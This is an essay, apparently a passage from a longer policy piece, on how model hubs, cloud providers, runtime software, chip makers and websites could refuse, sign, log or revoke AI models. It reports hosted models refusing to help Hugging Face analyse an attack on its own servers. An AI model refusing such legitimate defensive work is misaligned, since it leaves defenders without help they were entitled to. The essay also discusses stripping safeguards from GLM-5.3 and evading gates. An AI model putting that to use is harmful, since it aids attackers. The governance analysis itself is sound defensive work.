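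The web's institutions may be easier to copy than its certificates. Grindal and colleagues (2024) stress that the web's cryptography works only because organisations agree on standards and procedures and negotiate over acceptable costs and risks. Hubs and cloud companies could likewise agree on which models to refuse and share the evidence, so that a banned uploader could not move to another participating hub. Aas's objection that swindlers would go elsewhere would still apply to any hub that stayed out.

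### Nobody may be looking for a harmful model

A bank knows which certificates it ordered, and IBM knows which models it has signed, so each could spot an impostor's entry in a log. But if someone removed the safeguards from GLM-5.3, uploaded the result under a pseudonym and described it honestly, its log entry would be true and no company would find its name misused.

Outsiders could search for fake or altered models. The security firm HiddenLayer reported the fake OpenAI project on Hugging Face, and a journalist found the altered versions of GLM-5.3 that the hub had left online. A hub could pay for such searches, or test the behaviour of models derived from the most capable ones.

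The people searching would still need to agree on what counts as harmful. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, studied incidents at Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai, another site for sharing models. They consider models among the trickiest things platforms have had to moderate, because a model can contain objectionable material and also serve as a general-purpose tool. A moderator can decide whether a photograph breaks the rules by looking at it, but to judge a model they have to predict what thousands of people will do with it.

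Outside searchers also see only what someone has published. Even an owner with a strong reason to look can miss something. Cloudflare missed Fina's false certificates for over a year.

### Who could refuse a model

Most of these replies work only if someone other than the model's user can refuse something. Five kinds of organisation could act as enforcement points.

| Enforcement point | Information available to it | What it could refuse | How people get around it |
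|---|---|---|---|
| Model hubs | Uploaded files, model cards, accounts and downloads | To host a model, or to let unverified people download it | Other hubs, direct transfers, new accounts |
| Cloud providers | Customers' payment details and use of chips, plus prompts if the provider runs the model | To open an account or rent out more chips | Several providers, other countries, privately owned machines |
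| Makers of model-running software | The model's hash and signature, on the user's own machine | To load unsigned or withdrawn models | Deleting the check or using an older version |
| Chip makers | Buyers' identities and, with new hardware, some details of what a chip is running | To sell chips or, with new hardware, to run unapproved work | Chips already sold, other manufacturers |
| Websites receiving agents | Requests, internet addresses, behaviour and any signature | To answer a request | Ordinary browsers, stolen accounts |

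Meiklejohn and colleagues would introduce checks at hubs first, because the software for building and running models is still changing too quickly. A hub can also keep a dangerous model from the general public. *Beyond the Binary* recommends limiting downloads of some highly capable models to researchers whose credentials the developer has verified. This could delay wider access, but only until one of the researchers leaks a copy.

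How much a cloud provider knows about its customers' work depends on what it sells. If it runs a model for them, software could scan their prompts and keep a record only when it found strong signs of a particular misuse, such as work on dangerous pathogens. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) describes this option, but warns that monitoring customers who rent bare machines and run their own models may require advances in privacy-protecting hardware. For these customers, the provider could instead look for suspicious patterns of chip use. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), software can recognise AI training this way when customers cooperate, but nobody has systematically tested the method on customers who disguise their work.

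Cloud companies could also check who their customers are, although some critics consider such checks incompatible with privacy rules. A customer refused by one company can divide the work among several others. Networks such as Petals make this easier by splitting a single request among computers with different owners.

The makers of programs like vLLM are the closest equivalent to browser makers. They could add a check for withdrawn models and switch it on by default. An attacker could remove the check, because the code is open, but it could still warn thousands of honest companies that a model they run has a serious flaw, much as a browser warning protects people who don't deliberately bypass it.

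*The open weight paradox* argues for moving control to the chips themselves, because weights spread like encryption software, while chips are physical objects that inspectors can find. Ansari also sees hardware as the fallback for models that run on private computers, where no provider can monitor them. The technology is at an early stage, and *The open weight paradox* recommends voluntary trials on the next generation of chips. The trials would not cover chips already in use. It is also hard to see how a chip could distinguish a search for software flaws to fix from a search for flaws to exploit, since the calculations are much the same.

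Websites can refuse an agent wherever its model runs. To help them recognise agents from known companies, Cloudflare has proposed a format in which anyone can publish a list of agents' signing keys and each site chooses whose lists to trust. The keeper of a popular list would have some of the power of a root program. But a signature identifies an organisation or an agent without showing what the agent will do, and a site that refuses a harmful agent protects only itself.

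### What the gates would cost

All these organisations would gain power over people who have done nothing wrong. In June 2026 Cloudflare announced that it was working with Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and Shopify on anonymous tokens that people and agents could show to websites as evidence that their traffic was not malicious. ai.rud.is (2026), a blog by someone who works on measuring the internet, predicts that such a token would start as optional and gradually become compulsory. At first, visitors with a token would skip a puzzle. As tokens spread, each site would treat visitors without one as slightly more suspect, until those visitors could hardly get in anywhere, although nobody had decided to exclude them.

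Requiring tokens to use the web would shut out groups such as archives, people with unusual browsers, and researchers who scan the internet for security weaknesses. Criminals could still buy tokens from dealers who collected them in bulk. The obvious way to stop this trade is to tie tokens to approved hardware, but that would give phone and computer makers control over who can use the web.

Cloudflare had defended such tokens two months earlier, arguing that websites already block and track visitors by cruder means. It acknowledged that a system built to prove one thing about a visitor could later be used to demand proof of other things. Its proposed limit is that anyone must still be able to build their own device and browser and use them to access the web. This is a good test, but Cloudflare has a commercial interest in whether the tokens pass it.

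Anonymous tokens would also do little to help investigators trace an agent to its operator, because they are designed to avoid identifying operators. According to Cloudflare, a system can have any two of decentralisation, anonymity and accountability, but not all three.

Gates can hinder defenders more directly. In July 2026 hosted models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack on its own servers. If a cloud company refused all automated searches for software flaws, it would obstruct the people who fix them, while a well-equipped criminal could run the searches on private machines. *The open weight paradox* similarly objects that restricting open weights without other measures moves the security problem to places that are harder to observe and govern.

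The threat of competition may deter hubs from abusing their position. Hugging Face's chief executive says that anyone unhappy with the company can copy its open-source software, and the analyst writing for SiliconANGLE considers this threat stronger than any promise Nvidia could make. But copying the software would not bring over the site's 18 million users.

Gates are easiest to justify when they are narrow. A hub that removes a file known to steal passwords needs little discretion and can publish its evidence for others to check. A hub or cloud company that tries to judge what people intend to do with a general-purpose model needs much more discretion. Its mistakes also mainly affect honest users, because they don't evade it. ai.rud.is suggests safeguards for tokens that would suit other gates too, including several independent issuers and a way to appeal a refusal.

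### A hosted model

Suppose the imaginary company agents.example runs a hosted model, and a customer uses one of its agents to place fraudulent orders at shop.example.

A public log could list the hash of every model version and server program the company uses. With hardware attestation, customers could then confirm that they were getting the same version as everyone else, as iPhones do with Apple's servers. Ansari found that cloud companies already sell suitable hardware, but that the big AI providers do not offer customers this proof through their ordinary interfaces. The log would contain nothing about the fraud, however. To investigate that, shop.example would trace the signed requests to agents.example, whose private records could identify the customer.

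Gatekeeping works fairly well here because agents.example needs other organisations to accept it. If it ignored complaints, shop.example and other sites could refuse its agents, much as browsers refuse certificates from a careless authority. The company's cloud supplier could also threaten to cut it off, and regulators would know whom to fine.

The company can revoke access by itself, by closing the customer's account or withdrawing the model. Withdrawal is also reversible. Cody (2026) recounts in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* that Anthropic switched off two models worldwide in June 2026 because of an American export order, and that the government lifted the order nearly three weeks later in return for additional safeguards.

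All of this fails if the company does not notice the misuse, or if the company is the wrongdoer and a government protects it. It also fails if a thief copies the weights, because the thief can then run the model without the company's servers.

### An open-weight model at an honest company

Suppose bank.example downloads a compressed version of an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers to answer customers' questions. The bank is in much the same position as someone using a browser, because it wants to avoid a bad model and will run whatever checks protect it.

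If the original developer and the account that compressed the model both sign their files and log the signatures, the bank can verify that nobody has replaced either set of files. The signatures don't prove that the compressed version came from the original, so the bank would need a lineage test for that. Neither method would detect a backdoor that was already in the original.

The bank can act as its own root program by keeping a list of publishers it accepts and setting its servers to refuse models from anyone else. This protects the bank as long as its staff do not run models outside the system. The bank could share the work of vetting publishers with other banks.

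Revocation is the weakest of the three tools in this case, although it need not be. If the developer announces a backdoor, someone at the bank has to read the announcement and know that the bank's compressed model descends from the affected one. Software could make this connection automatically if developers published signed lists of withdrawn models and the bank kept a complete bill of materials. A list of hashes alone would miss the bank's compressed version.

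The bank might still hesitate to switch the model off. A website can replace a certificate with another that does the same job, but a replacement model may answer differently and needs testing first. DigiCert's customers struggled to meet a 24-hour deadline just for replacing certificates, which is a much simpler change. The bank could prepare by keeping a second, tested model ready. It could also borrow the idea of expiry by setting its servers to stop running any model that its security staff had not reapproved in the last 90 days. It would then not depend on hearing about every announcement.

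### An altered copy in an attacker's hands

Finally, suppose a criminal downloads GLM-5.3, removes its safeguards and uses it to break into companies.

A log of Z.ai's releases would contain nothing about the altered copy, and a lineage test on its weights would show that it came from GLM-5.3 but would not identify the criminal.

Z.ai and the model hubs can hinder a criminal only until the criminal has the weights. After that, if the criminal rents a server, the cloud company may notice unusual activity or hold payment details that can be traced to a person. If the criminal owns the machine, no provider has records of what the model does.

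Revocation does not affect this copy, because the criminal's software will check for withdrawn models only if the criminal wants it to. Before releasing a model, developers can try to make its safeguards harder to remove. Casper and colleagues think this can only make removal laborious, because enough further training can undo any safeguard.

Only the targets can still stop the attack. They can fix the flaws the model is looking for, limit what a stolen password gives access to, and block suspicious requests. These measures work equally well against an unknown model and a human attacker, so the victim does not need to know which it is facing.
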